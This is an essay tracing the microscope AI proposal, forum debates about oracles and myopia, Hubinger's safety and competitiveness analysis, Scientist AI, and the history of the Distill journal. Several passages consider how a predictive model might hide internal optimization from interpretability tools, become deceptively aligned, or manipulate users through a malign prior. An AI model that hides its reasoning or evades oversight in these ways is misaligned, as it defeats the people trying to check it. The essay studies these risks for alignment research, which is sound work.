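According to evhub's post, the insights in Olah's version could guide actions with a human in the loop "or in some automated way". If another program acted on them automatically, people would lose the protection of having to understand an insight before acting on it.

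### What would make it safe

Ofer, a commenter on evhub's post, asked whether the proposal assumed that reinforcement learning was more dangerous than other kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training strengthens those that bring a reward, whereas a predictive model only learns to fill in missing or future parts of its data. Olah confirmed that he thought reinforcement-learning agents raised a much wider range of accident concerns. He endorsed an explanation by another commenter, Gurkenglas, of why a microscope should also be safer than an oracle.

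Gurkenglas pointed out that an oracle's makers must give it an incentive to answer questions usefully. That incentive can go wrong, for instance if the oracle learns to give answers that people like. A microscope only receives data and builds an internal model of it, which people then extract. It needs no incentive to answer, because "microscopes cannot help but understand".

Ofer was not convinced. Ofer objected that a microscope also has to be trained, and that training a model to predict text puts just as much pressure on it to give useful answers, in this case about which word comes next. Ofer thought a model was a microscope because of how people used it after training, so they should only use training procedures that were already safe, and could not train an arbitrarily capable model and rely on the label "microscope" to protect them.

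In reply, Gurkenglas argued that a microscope would be useful even if its goals were bad, since an accurate picture of the world helps a system pursue almost any goal. Gurkenglas proposed giving it almost no information, so that it could not design an attack on humans. Researchers could train a system on an abstract game such as Nomic, in which players change the rules, and study the result to learn about AI design. Byrnes replied that this might be safer but would be much less useful, since such a system would reveal nothing about the cause of Alzheimer's disease. Byrnes added that the system might still learn quite a lot about the world by observing its own algorithm.

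Byrnes thought the important safety feature was that the AI does not model the downstream consequences of its outputs. Manipulating someone requires anticipating how they will react, so a system that never considers the effects of its outputs can't do it. A robot vacuum cleaner could not work under this restriction, because it has to predict where each motor setting will take it. An oracle might report what its model of the world implies, or it might choose its answer for the effect on the listener. To get the safe kind, Byrnes proposed training the world model first and having people build the interface separately, so that the training never shapes what the interface shows. He thought interpretability tools were about as good an interface as any. Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he wanted from "myopia", his term for a model that chooses its output by some fixed standard and not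 by the output's consequences.

Byrnes's condition is the most useful of the three answers because it gives researchers a specific property to look for. But reading a model's internals does not guarantee that the model has it. A predictor trained on a large part of the internet may well have learned about researchers who inspect neural networks, and if it had goals of its own, it might arrange its internals with them in mind. Byrnes regarded the safety of predictive training as an open question. He half-joked about running it on an encrypted computer in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and only then digging up the machine to look at the world model. Even then, he wrote, a misaligned system might have left booby traps on the hard drive. Training and interface would also stop being separate if trainers began to correct the model for how it looked in the interface.

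Byrnes hoped that the Clarity team would extract causal relationships as well as find features. He imagined an interface that searched these relationships for ways to bring about an outcome people wanted. Hubinger said that Olah's team was working on "stuff like this". But such a search would produce plans, and people who followed them would again be using a tool AI.

### Hubinger's procedure

In a paper published in May 2020, when he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reduced microscope AI to two steps:

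1. Train a predictive model on the data people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model isn't performing any optimization.
2. Use the tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and let this knowledge guide human decisions.

He used "optimization" to mean mesa-optimization, in which the trained model itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. The check in the first step partly answers Ofer's objection because it happens during training.

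Hubinger judged each of the eleven proposals by two tests of safety and two of competitiveness, meaning whether a safer approach can match the alternatives in cost and usefulness. He cautioned that these were his own versions of the proposals and that their inventors might describe them differently.

### Outer alignment and the malign prior

A model is outer aligned if people would like the model that really did what its training objective rewards. A microscope's objective is accurate prediction. Although that seems harmless, Hubinger thought that microscope AI was probably not outer aligned, if the term refers to how the model behaves when its prediction error is as low as possible. He based this on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about the universal prior.

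The universal prior is an idealised method of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and gives the shorter ones more weight:

weight of a program ∝ 2^(−length in bits)

A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times as much weight. The method predicts what comes next by taking a weighted combination of the predictions from all the programs that fit the data.

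Christiano argues that some fairly short programs might simulate entire universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere was making important decisions with the universal prior. They could then make their universe output correct predictions until it had enough weight in the overall forecast, and output a false one when it would benefit them. People call the prior malign because, in that case, a nearly perfect predictor would be passing on the forecasts of beings trying to manipulate its users.

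Hubinger did not think this ruled out microscope AI. No computer can calculate the universal prior, and practical approximations to it might be completely fine. If interpretability tools can detect and prevent optimization, they might eliminate the problem. The argument concerns an ideal very far from any trained network, so it is little guide to how likely the danger is in practice. But it does undermine the assurance that a model must be safe because it only predicts.

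### Inner alignment and searches inside a world model

Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training produces a model that is actually trying to achieve its training objective. Most of Hubinger's proposals need some account of what the model is trying to do. Microscope AI instead aims for a model that isn't trying to do anything. If the tools detect a search, developers stop without having to establish whether its objective was good. Hubinger considered this a major benefit because it avoids many of the worst problems in inner alignment.

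It may be impossible to predict the world well without any optimization, though. Suppose a model has to predict which of three roads a driver will take to work. The roads take 20, 25 and 30 minutes, and the driver always wants the fastest:

predicted road = the road with the shortest travel time

A model could learn the driver's habits and predict that they will take the 20-minute road without comparing travel times. If a bridge closes and that road now takes 40 minutes, the habit gives the wrong answer, and the model has to search for the fastest road, just as the driver does, to make its prediction. A model of an economy or a war would have to work out what many people and organisations were likely to choose, and those choices are much harder than picking a road.

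Hubinger thought that any world model that could answer questions such as "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x" would probably have to run some kind of optimization. Developers would have to exclude these questions, find a way to estimate the answers without optimization, or make sure that the searches were safe. A microscope for particle physics would lose very little without these questions, but one for economics would have little left to show. To recognise a safe search, researchers would need to know what the model does with the result. Searching for a driver's best road to predict what the driver will do is presumably harmless, while searching for the output that best serves some goal of the model's own is the kind people fear, and the two calculations might look much alike inside the model.

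Even if the distinction is sound in theory, the tools have to catch a dangerous search in time. A model might start to optimize, become deceptive and hide what it was doing before anyone noticed. Microscope AI also cannot replace auditing, because its first step requires an audit good enough to show that the model contains no hidden search, a stricter standard than Olah had set for a mulligan.

Hubinger's paper also describes STEM AI, a related proposal in which developers would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics and use its answers directly. The restriction is meant to keep the model from learning enough about people to trick them. Hubinger noted that such a model could not help with alignment research, which involves thinking about humans. A model used as a microscope can contain knowledge about people, so it avoids this limitation but lacks STEM AI's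 protection against deception.

### The two tests of competitiveness

Training competitiveness is the question of whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry out the procedure without losing the whole lead. Hubinger was fairly optimistic about training the predictor. GPT-2, the language model OpenAI had released in 2019, had shown how much a network could achieve by learning to predict text. He was less sure how much work it would take to extract what such a model had learned, which would depend on how good the tools were.

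Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger called this "perhaps the biggest question mark" over microscope AI. Better human understanding can't control a robot's hand, and it doesn't help with small decisions that must be made so often that hiring a person to make them would cost too much. Microscope AI is better suited to running a company or directing a research programme, which involve a few important decisions, so having a person make them adds little to the cost. Customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, because people are easier to negotiate with. The knowledge might also help people build other systems safely, and those could do the remaining jobs.

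### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

The essayist Gwern had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that any plan of this sort would be unstable. Gwern expected users and designers to keep turning tools into agents because agents are more useful.

Gwern was mainly answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI in 2011 and 2012. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. He observed that an agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can have the machine show its result to a person instead. Karnofsky expected even very advanced AI to normally work this way.

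Gwern gave an economic reason for thinking otherwise. People don't want good advice about how to drive somewhere; they want to be there without having to drive. Keeping a person in the process also limits how fast it can become, by a rule known as Amdahl's law:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ the human's share of the total time

If an AI takes nine hours to do a job and a person then takes one hour to check it, speeding up the AI can never make the whole job more than ten times faster. In high-speed trading, Gwern wrote, a firm whose human overseers account for half the delay can at best double its speed by improving its AI, which would leave it at a crippling disadvantage. People may also stop adding much value. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly won by exploiting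 the opposing human's mistakes, including mouse slips.

Gwern's other reason was that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think, or which experiment to try next can learn more from less. Suppose a system must find a hidden point on a line of length 1, and can ask which side of the point any location is on. With random locations, it needs on the order of 1,000 answers to find the point to within a thousandth. If it always asks about the middle of the remaining stretch, it needs ten, because each answer halves the stretch and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, reaching an error of ε on this problem takes roughly 1/ε random examples, but roughly log(1/ε) well-chosen ones. Gwern also cited DeepMind's AlphaGo, which reached a professional level at Go by imitating human games and became superhuman after playing against itself. And an agent can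 always choose to only answer questions, so in principle it can match any tool.

The economic argument is the stronger one, and it applies even more to microscopes than to the tools Gwern had in mind. The human share of the time is much larger with a microscope, because the user has to extract the knowledge, understand it and work out what to do, whereas a tool's user only has to read an answer.

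The argument about intelligence uses the word "action" very broadly. Gwern counts it as an action when a network selects which parts of its input to focus on. These selections have no effect outside the network, and GPT-2 made them constantly while only predicting text. A microscope can get all the benefits of such internal actions. It would miss the benefits of trying things out in the world, although scientists who found a gap in what it had learned could run an experiment and add the results to its data.

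The forum post *Tools want to become agents* makes a simpler argument. If people ask a tool AI for the best plan that uses the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself. It may be cleverer than anyone else available, so the best plan may well be to use it as an agent. People don't ask a microscope AI for plans, so it would not suggest this, but its owners could easily think of it themselves.

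### Where Olah thought it might still work

According to evhub, Olah mostly agreed with Gwern that agents would be more competitive, at least by default, so he bet mainly on his other three benefits. He still considered the question open, however. Nobody has to build agents, and evhub's post said they were the default path because many people saw them as the shortest way to general intelligence.

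The post described two situations in which microscopes might have a chance. In one, the machine-learning community turns away from agents and towards understanding its models, which Olah thought was possible. In the other, the community stays much as it was, but interpretability tools are really good and the largest group of AI developers has a strong lead over the next largest. Its lead would let that group work with microscopes for quite some time. It might use that time to find out how to align agents, or to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position too strong for any rival to challenge.

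How much time a lead buys depends on how much slower microscopes are. If the leader and its rival both progress at steady rates, then

time until the rival catches up = lead ÷ (rival's speed − 1)

where the lead is measured in months of the leader's own progress and the rival's speed is a multiple of the leader's. With a lead of 12 months, a rival whose agents make it 50% faster catches up in 24 months. A rival that is three times as fast needs only six. The plan is therefore most practical when microscopes are nearly competitive anyway. It also requires a leader willing to spend its lead on caution, and the post doesn't explain why the group that won the race would be the one to do so.

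### Scientist AI

By early 2025 the leading companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents, the path Olah had hoped they might avoid. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted a safer alternative. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate theories to account for the data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer.

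Like Byrnes, Bengio and colleagues worried about the effects of a system's own outputs. A published election forecast can change how people vote, so a forecaster could make its predictions come true by influencing events. They therefore suggested asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or could not affect anything. They also expected its theories to be fairly easy to interpret, as scientific theories are, and wanted people to be able to question it about its reasons. But they intended people to use the system's answers, which makes it closer to an oracle than a microscope.

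Scientist AI could help human researchers directly, or help them to build more intelligent systems safely. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents. Whenever an agent proposed an action, the system would estimate the risk, and the action would go ahead only if

P(harm | action, situation) < the level of risk people accept

This makes the proposal less vulnerable to Gwern's argument, because a guardrail can be sold to people who use agents and doesn't have to compete with agents as a microscope does. A guardrail would still slow agents down and block some of their actions, so developers in a hurry would have a reason to weaken it.

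Bengio and colleagues also claimed that their system would become safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. This makes the system safer only if that solution is benign, and Christiano's argument about the universal prior casts doubt on that. Bengio and colleagues argued in response that their choice of prior would favour honest theories over ones with hidden agendas.

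*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the proposal in more mathematical terms. The system estimates Q(y | x), the probability that a statement y is true given the information x. The paper calls the system honest if its estimate depends only on the data, the prior and the kinds of model it can consider, not on how useful the consequences of the answer would be. An honest system can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data. This condition is similar to the one Byrnes set out in 2019, but less strict. Byrnes wanted a system that doesn't model the consequences of its outputs, whereas this system may be able to predict them, as long as it never chooses an answer because of them.

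*AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a predictor might work with an agent, a separate program that receives the goal, makes plans and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts the likely effects of each action. The paper recommends adding other, partly independent checks so that the system's safety would not depend on the predictor's forecasts alone.

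## Distill as a way to change machine learning, and why it stopped

Deliberate design and microscope AI would both need many researchers who study models for a living. In 2019, though, a career in machine learning depended mostly on conference papers that beat the previous best score on a benchmark. Olah hoped that Distill, the journal he and Carter had launched in 2017, would help change that. At the launch, they had given a different reason for starting it, arguing that researchers explained their work badly and that those who explained it well got too little credit.

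### Research debt

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compared reaching the research level in a subject to climbing a mountain. Those who reach the top add stones to it, so the next generation has further to climb. Olah and Carter thought that much of this climb, which people tend to be proud of, was unnecessary because earlier researchers could have built paths and staircases. The name comes from "technical debt", which programmers create when they write hasty code that somebody must fix later. Research debt includes poor explanations, clumsy notation and ideas that nobody has properly digested.

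An author can put more effort into an explanation so that readers need less. The author makes that effort once, while every reader pays the cost of understanding. If each researcher in a field has to follow the work of N colleagues, then

hours per researcher = a + bN

where a is the time it takes to write up one's own ideas and b is the time it takes to understand each colleague's. Suppose that a write-up takes 10 hours and a reader needs 5 hours to understand it. With 100 colleagues, each researcher spends 510 hours. If everyone spends 40 hours on writing and this cuts the reading time to 2 hours, the total drops to 240. In a group with only five colleagues to follow, the same change raises the total from 35 hours to 50, so the extra care pays off only in larger fields. In any field, the extra 30 hours fall on the author and the savings go to other people.

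Olah and Carter thought that some researchers might want their work to look difficult, but that most good researchers explained their work badly because they found that explaining it well wasn't worth taking time away from new results. Many people wanted to do this work, which the essay called distillation, but had no career path, nowhere to learn it and few role models. Delegating it to non-experts would not help, because a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much understanding as the original discovery.

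The argument was partly personal. On his website that month, Olah (2017) wrote that his main contribution to the field seemed to be that he could both understand machine learning and draw, and that his work had often felt illegitimate to him. The idea of research debt was his answer to those doubts. He also wanted a neutral place to publish, because a personal blog gives most of the credit to its owner and a company's blog shuts out collaborators from elsewhere.

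The launch announcements made the same case. In a Google research blog post titled *Distill*, Carter and Olah (2017) wrote that machine learning had plenty of conferences and journals but none for this kind of work, partly because a PDF cannot hold an interactive diagram, and that without a venue many contributions did not count as academic. They planned a journal, a prize, and software for making interactive articles, with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Nielsen (2017), in Y Combinator's announcement, also titled *Distill*, described articles in which readers could change a model, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately. He added that Google Scholar would list the articles, which would help their authors get credit.

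### Safety in the founding texts

*Research Debt* doesn't mention AI safety, and neither do Carter and Olah's announcement or Olah's personal post. In OpenAI's statement, also titled *Distill*, Brockman and Karpathy (2017) praised the journal as a way to explain machine learning with modern web technology. DeepMind's *Distill* is about communication and "demystified" research. Nielsen came a little closer to the subject when he ended by saying that he had left out many of the ideas about Distill that most excited him, especially its connections to "intelligence augmentation, and to humane AI".

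The one explicit reference to safety is on Distill's mission page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*. Under a heading about transparency, the page argues that people should make machine-learning techniques transparent "so we can understand and safely control how they work". The page has no date. It still advertises the prizes, which suggests that much of the text is early, but the phrase could date from after the launch.

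Olah had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before, so he may well have had safety in mind. An announcement on behalf of several sponsors was not an obvious place to bring it up. That explanation fits his personal post less well, since he wrote frankly there about his insecurities and his strong feelings about animal welfare, and gave three reasons for moving to Distill. Safety was probably a secondary motive in 2017, if it was one at all, and Olah worked out the fuller argument later.

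### The plan to reform the field

By 2019, according to Hubinger, Olah wanted a machine learning field that put understanding first. A large share of researchers would study existing models without trying to build better ones, and might, for example, catalogue the circuits that appear in many different networks. Hubinger noted that much of this work would amount to using models as microscopes, and he expected the safety benefits of deliberate design to follow.

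Olah thought current researchers might switch to interpretability for three reasons. Few laboratories could afford to train the largest models, and researchers elsewhere could stay relevant by studying interpretability. The subject was young and had many easy discoveries left, so impressive results should come quickly. It also suited traditional scientific virtues, which many people find motivating even when their field does not reward those virtues.

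But researchers also needed jobs, and the people who hired and promoted them judged them by benchmark results, or occasionally theorems. Olah intended Distill as an "adapter" between that system and the new style of research. It had the trappings of an academic journal, so that other researchers would cite its articles and committees would take them seriously. Unlike most journals, it accepted visualizations of models as well as articles that only explained existing ideas, and it could display the interactive diagrams that interpretability research often needs.

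Olah also hoped to attract people from other fields, above all neuroscientists and systems biologists. Neuroscientists trace connections and pathways in animal brains, and systems biologists do something similar with the proteins in a cell. He thought their standards of evidence, experience with recurring patterns and intuition might be as useful as expertise in machine learning. In return, they could expect funding, a supply of new results to publish and much easier experiments, because a researcher can read every connection in an artificial network exactly and repeat an experiment as often as necessary.

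Filan's review of the post gives a reason for caution about this, although he was making a different point. He wrote that people have concepts that other people easily understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. The recruits would therefore come from a field that had not solved its own version of the problem. Olah would presumably reply that neuroscientists had far worse access to the brain than researchers have to a neural network.

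The public argument that Olah and Carter made for Distill in 2017 holds if readers learn machine learning with less effort. For the 2019 safety argument to hold, the journal must change what a whole field counts as good research, and the changed field must then build safer systems. One of Distill's most admired articles, by Gabriel Goh, explained momentum, a technique for speeding up training. It probably saved its readers a great deal of work, but it did little to reward anyone for looking inside a trained model.

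### How the journal worked

Olah and Carter edited Distill as volunteers, on top of their research jobs. Nielsen, Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind sat on its steering committee. Olah contributed $25,000 of the prize's $125,000 endowment, and DeepMind and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also helped fund it.

According to Distill's guide for authors, an editor first took one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was suitable. Outside reviewers then spent one to three months judging whether it advanced the research community's discussion, whether its description of the work matched the results, and how well it communicated. The whole process took place on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, and the reviews of accepted articles became public. Readers could still raise problems after publication, and if an author ignored a serious one, the journal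 might display it in the margin of the article.

According to the guide, a good article often took more than 100 hours. Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, described having to delete his draft of a Distill article on reinforcement learning and start from scratch a couple of times. He advised others to expect both the work and the review to take about twice as long as for a conference paper. He was still glad he had done it. He wrote that Distill valued understanding what a model does, while elsewhere it was hard to publish without a table of state-of-the-art results, and that he often learned as much from one Distill paper as from ten conference papers.

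Distill's editorial update (2018), published that August, reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper across 12 papers. That average would have put Distill in the top 2% of academic journals, though the editors admitted that the comparison was unfair to journals that published more. Some articles linked to notebooks, web pages where readers can rerun and alter the code. More than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3% of those who viewed those articles.

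The editors had received 59 entries for the prize, including lecture series many hours long, and had failed to award it on time. They had also promised more help than they could give. Few researchers had the design skills that a Distill article required, so the editors had been teaching them, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. At that rate, 12 articles would take 240 to 960 hours, or 6 to 24 full working weeks, not counting time spent on rejected articles. The editors removed mentoring from the review policy and began assessing articles as submitted.

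### Whether Distill was a Google house journal

Two months before that update, Kent Anderson, the founder of a blog on academic publishing, had criticised Distill in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). Olah and Carter called the journal independent, but Anderson found no record of a separate organisation, and Google owned the web domain. Only one paper had appeared so far that year. He had emailed the editors and an adviser but got no answer.

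Anderson's main complaint was about who wrote for the journal. He counted 26 authors, of whom 21 worked for Google and 12 had been editors. He reached the last figure by adding six articles by Olah, five by Carter and one by Arvind Satyanarayan, so he seems to have counted bylines rather than people, and the 12 are really three editors. His point still holds, because Olah had co-written six of the ten articles published by then. Anderson also suspected that Google was keeping its name off the journal to avoid a publisher's legal liabilities, but he offered only circumstantial evidence.

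One commenter replied that companies such as IBM and Bell Labs had long had house journals, and Anderson answered that those journals carried their companies' names. Anderson had also listed what Distill should do if it wanted people to take it seriously, such as adding an editorial board and a layer of management. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, replied that people already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publications needed to adapt. He also dismissed The Scholarly Kitchen as largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies. Downes may have been right about Distill's reputation, but this doesn't answer the complaint about editors publishing their own work.

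The August update does not name Anderson, but it addresses some of the same problems. The editors wrote that conflicts of interest are common in a small community, where most people know one another. They had been asking the steering committee to find independent editors, and now set up a regular procedure. A researcher at arm's length from the authors would serve as acting editor for any paper that an editor had written or could not judge objectively. Satyanarayan had also joined as a third editor. After Olah moved to OpenAI in October, he, Carter and Satyanarayan, who was by then at MIT, worked at three different institutions. This weakened the charge that Distill belonged to Google, although the editors continued to write for the journal.

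### The hiatus

In a hiatus editorial on 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. Articles already under review would go ahead, and authors could add to existing series. Olah, Cammarata, Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the editorial.

Distill's founders explained in the editorial that they had created the journal as "an adapter between traditional and online scientific publishing". Hubinger had used the word "adapter" in 2019 when writing about a new style of research, while the editorial was about new formats, such as interactive articles and visualizations. In both cases, publishing in a journal would give authors the credit they needed for their careers.

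The editors no longer believed this theory. They thought a journal made little difference to how institutions judged unusual work, because the more liberal ones took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and the more conservative ones were unmoved even when a journal published it. They had also concluded that authors were held back mainly by the work itself, rather than by a lack of places to publish. The articles took an enormous amount of effort, and few people had both the scientific and the design skills.

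The editors gave no figures for either claim. They had good grounds for the claim about effort because they had spent years helping authors finish their articles. They were less able to judge how hiring and promotion committees had treated those authors, and a survey would have been useful. The citation figures from 2018 show that researchers used the articles, but not that committees gave anyone credit for them.

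Much of the editorial is about the volunteer editors' workload. On some early articles, they had spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams, writing and structure, which the editorial compares to writing a short article. They had since cut back, but each submission still took significant work. Their help also tended to come too late, because authors had already settled an article's foundations by the time they submitted it.

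Mentoring authors also conflicted with judging their work. An editor might spend weeks championing an author's work and then have to reject it. Some editors contributed so much that the authors offered to make them co-authors. The editors thought this would often have been fair, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently. Even if someone else made the decision, accepting would add to the number of Distill articles written by its own editors, which critics already took as a sign of corruption.

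The editors' response to that criticism was their fullest answer to complaints like Anderson's. They wrote that very few people had the skill and enthusiasm to make such articles, and that naturally some of those people ran the journal. In several cases, an author had become an editor only after writing the article. They considered the editors' own articles one of the good things about Distill, and had declined to publish several that they believed readers would value, only because of how it would look. This is a reasonable defence of the articles, but it is also a reason for the editors to publish them in a journal they don't run.

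Several volunteers burned out, which the editors blamed on these conflicting goals and the impossibly high standards they had set themselves. Reviews had become slow, and the editors were no longer sure the process was worth the authors' time. They also worried that Distill might be discouraging others from starting something better. They considered handing it to a new team but preferred to preserve what they called its "weird and idiosyncratic vision". They now recommended self-publication for most articles, and pointed to the researcher David Ha, who had put articles on stand-alone websites using Distill's free template. Such a site could give authors from several institutions a neutral place to publish, without the burdens of a journal.

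All these reasons concern publishing and the work it takes, and would apply equally to a journal of interactive articles in another field. The editors did not claim that neural networks had proved too hard to understand, and they said they were proud of what they had published.

As of 2026, Distill remains on indefinite hiatus, according to its website, and no longer accepts submissions. The website dates the journal's operation from 2016 to 2021, which includes several informal months before the launch.

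### The Transformer Circuits thread

Olah's new group at Anthropic followed the editorial's advice five months later, in December 2021, when it began to publish on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The site is named after the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The group wrote that the work "builds heavily on the original Circuits thread on Distill". The first batch included a long paper, a set of exercises, some rough video talks and notes on the group's software. One program helped researchers working in the programming language Python to make interactive diagrams for the web.

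In 2018 Distill's editors feared that their high standards gave authors a reason to hold back results until they were fully mature. The new venue also solved this problem, because Anthropic's group publishes informal updates there alongside its papers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) asks readers to treat its results like those of a colleague talking for a few minutes at a lab meeting. People outside the company have called the site a publication in its own right, including the host of Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

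Distill's neutrality did not carry over to the Transformer Circuits thread, which belongs to a single company that also develops and sells AI models. No independent editor decides what appears on it, so it is much closer to a house journal than Distill was. It does carry the company's name, which counts in its favor by the standard Anderson set in his reply about IBM. But readers who want to know whether interpretability can make models safe have good reason to want judges who do not work for the developer.

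### How much credit Distill deserves

Interpretability has grown a great deal since Olah's first years at Google, when hardly anyone worked on it. In April 2024 Olah, Carter and their colleagues published a recruitment notice for Anthropic's interpretability team in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They described mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a network's actual computations, as "a small field, although growing quite quickly". Anthropic's team was still publishing in 2026, with contributions from researchers on its fellowship programme.

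Distill deserves some of the credit for this. It published the Circuits articles before any comparable site existed. In a post, Hubinger welcomed the first of them, *Zoom In*, as a big step towards Olah's reformed field because it made concrete claims that other researchers could test. The Anthropic group took up the same line of research and published it on a website that had much in common with Distill.

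It is much harder to show that the growth happened the way Olah had planned. He expected researchers to publish in a respectable journal, receive academic credit and build careers on understanding models. Many of the careers seem to have come instead from AI companies, which had money and increasingly powerful language models that nobody understood. Companies can hire interpretability researchers regardless of what universities count as a publication. The field might have grown almost as fast if Olah and his colleagues had put the same articles on their own website in 2017, and the editors' reasons for closing Distill suggest that they would have agreed.

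Distill's failure is evidence against one step in the safety argument, the claim that a new venue could change what researchers get credit for. It doesn't weaken the claim that people who understand their models build safer ones, or rule out other ways of getting more people to study models, such as paying them. Around the end of 2020, while Distill was still running, Filan thought the journal was an interesting step, but the rewards for interpretability still looked too small to him for the effort, compared with other work an enterprising researcher could do.

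The public argument has had a more lasting influence. Posit (2020), which makes data analysis software, built a free tool on Distill's web framework so that scientists could publish articles and websites in a similar style. *The Distill Template* (2025) repackaged the format for technical bloggers. The idea of research debt also spread. Alignment researchers quoted the essay on their forum's page about explaining research, *Distillation & Pedagogy*, which Raemon edited in 2020. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) still treated both the idea and the journal as models for better research communication. Templates reduce the technical work, but an author still needs to understand the subject, design the diagrams and find the time, which the editors had identified as the real obstacle.

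Filan hoped that the results of Olah's attempt to reorient machine learning would be clear in about five years, which have now passed. Interpretability has become an established speciality with its own jobs and venues, but AI companies still introduce new models with tables of benchmark scores.

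## Whether work on image classifiers was alignment research

Many people now work on interpretability for the sake of AI safety. The founding work was on image classifiers, such as programs that tell beagles from retrievers, and it is less obvious that this counts as alignment research. That depends partly on why the researchers did it, and partly on whether anything they learned from a classifier could help with a system that has goals.

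### The reasons the group gave

The group explained the reasons for its work in print several times, beginning with the tutorial *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which contains no safety argument.

| Date | Text | Reasons given for the work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* | A "growing sense" that people need to be able to interpret neural networks |
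| March 2018 | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Confidence about how models will behave in the real world, detecting bias, and scientific curiosity; also proposes feedback on a model's reasoning |
| March 2019 | OpenAI's announcement of activation atlases | Auditing networks and making sure they are safe where the stakes are high; "safety-relevant research" |
| November 2019 | evhub's summary of Olah's views | Four ways to reduce the dangers of advanced AI |
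| March 2020 | *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues | Opens by comparing the work to cell biology after the invention of the microscope |

The 2019 announcement is the first of these to put safety near the front. Olah and Schubert, who wrote it for OpenAI, pointed out that a company deploying critical software can review every path through the code or even prove that it works, and that nobody could do this for a neural network. But they said the errors people might worry about most were "fairness and bias issues". Olah gave VentureBeat similar reasons when the atlases came out, mentioning scientific interest first and then the value of auditing systems that people might deploy in the real world. None of these reasons was specific to the alignment problem.

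Only the November 2019 summary connects the work to AI that might rival or surpass people, and evhub wrote it partly because Olah's thoughts on the subject "haven't really been recorded previously". Olah may have thought of the connection earlier, since he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and called his September 2018 talk at MIT "Interpretability and Safety". The articles were for machine-learning researchers, most of whom needed no safety argument to be interested. When Google announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan said that how neural networks do what they do was one of the most exciting questions in deep learning.

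Ben Pace, who helped run the Alignment Forum, suggested under evhub's post that Olah kept going because he had made a lot of progress and saw no principled reason why it should stop. Olah agreed that this described his optimism fairly, but said he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He had been obsessed with the insides of neural networks for almost seven years and found the partial answers beautiful. The remark suggests that he would have studied networks with or without a safety argument. It does not show that he cared little about safety, because he was contrasting beauty with confidence that the work would succeed.

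Later descriptions make the motive sound more uniform. In 2024 Bereska and Gavves wrote that mechanistic interpretability stands out partly for its "strong motivation towards AI safety". That may well be true of the people who joined in the 2020s, but it does not reliably describe the group's motives in 2017. Olah had warned that some of his colleagues did not share his views on safety.

### What a classifier cannot show

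InceptionV1 retains no information from one image to the next, and its output doesn't affect which image comes next. It doesn't pursue goals, whereas alignment researchers mostly worry about systems that do.

The gap is widest for deceptive alignment. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher who publishes on the forum under his first name, later went through the usual justifications for interpretability and rejected most of them. In passing, Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, listed four things that people generally think a model needs before it can be deceptively aligned:

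- It pursues goals.
- Its goals extend over a long time, or beyond a single episode of training.
- It has a concept of the goal it is being trained on.
- It is aware of its own situation.

InceptionV1 has none of them, so a researcher could understand every neuron in it without ever seeing what the tools are eventually supposed to find. The auditing game could not supply an example either, because a classifier does nothing to hide a planted flaw.

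In his reply to Pace under evhub's post, Olah said the classic response to his work was that "models with X are different", where X might be planning, reinforcement learning, language, recurrence (feeding a network's state back into it), size or the lack of visual features. He thought this was a reasonable concern, more so for some values of X than others, and that the work might stop making progress. But he remembered that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models either, and he saw a risk that critics would keep changing what the work had to show.

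That is a good answer to someone who thinks language models or very large models will be too hard to understand, but a weaker one to someone worried about planning. Larger classifiers still don't plan, so ten years of progress in understanding how classifiers detect curves and dog ears would not include a single example of planning.

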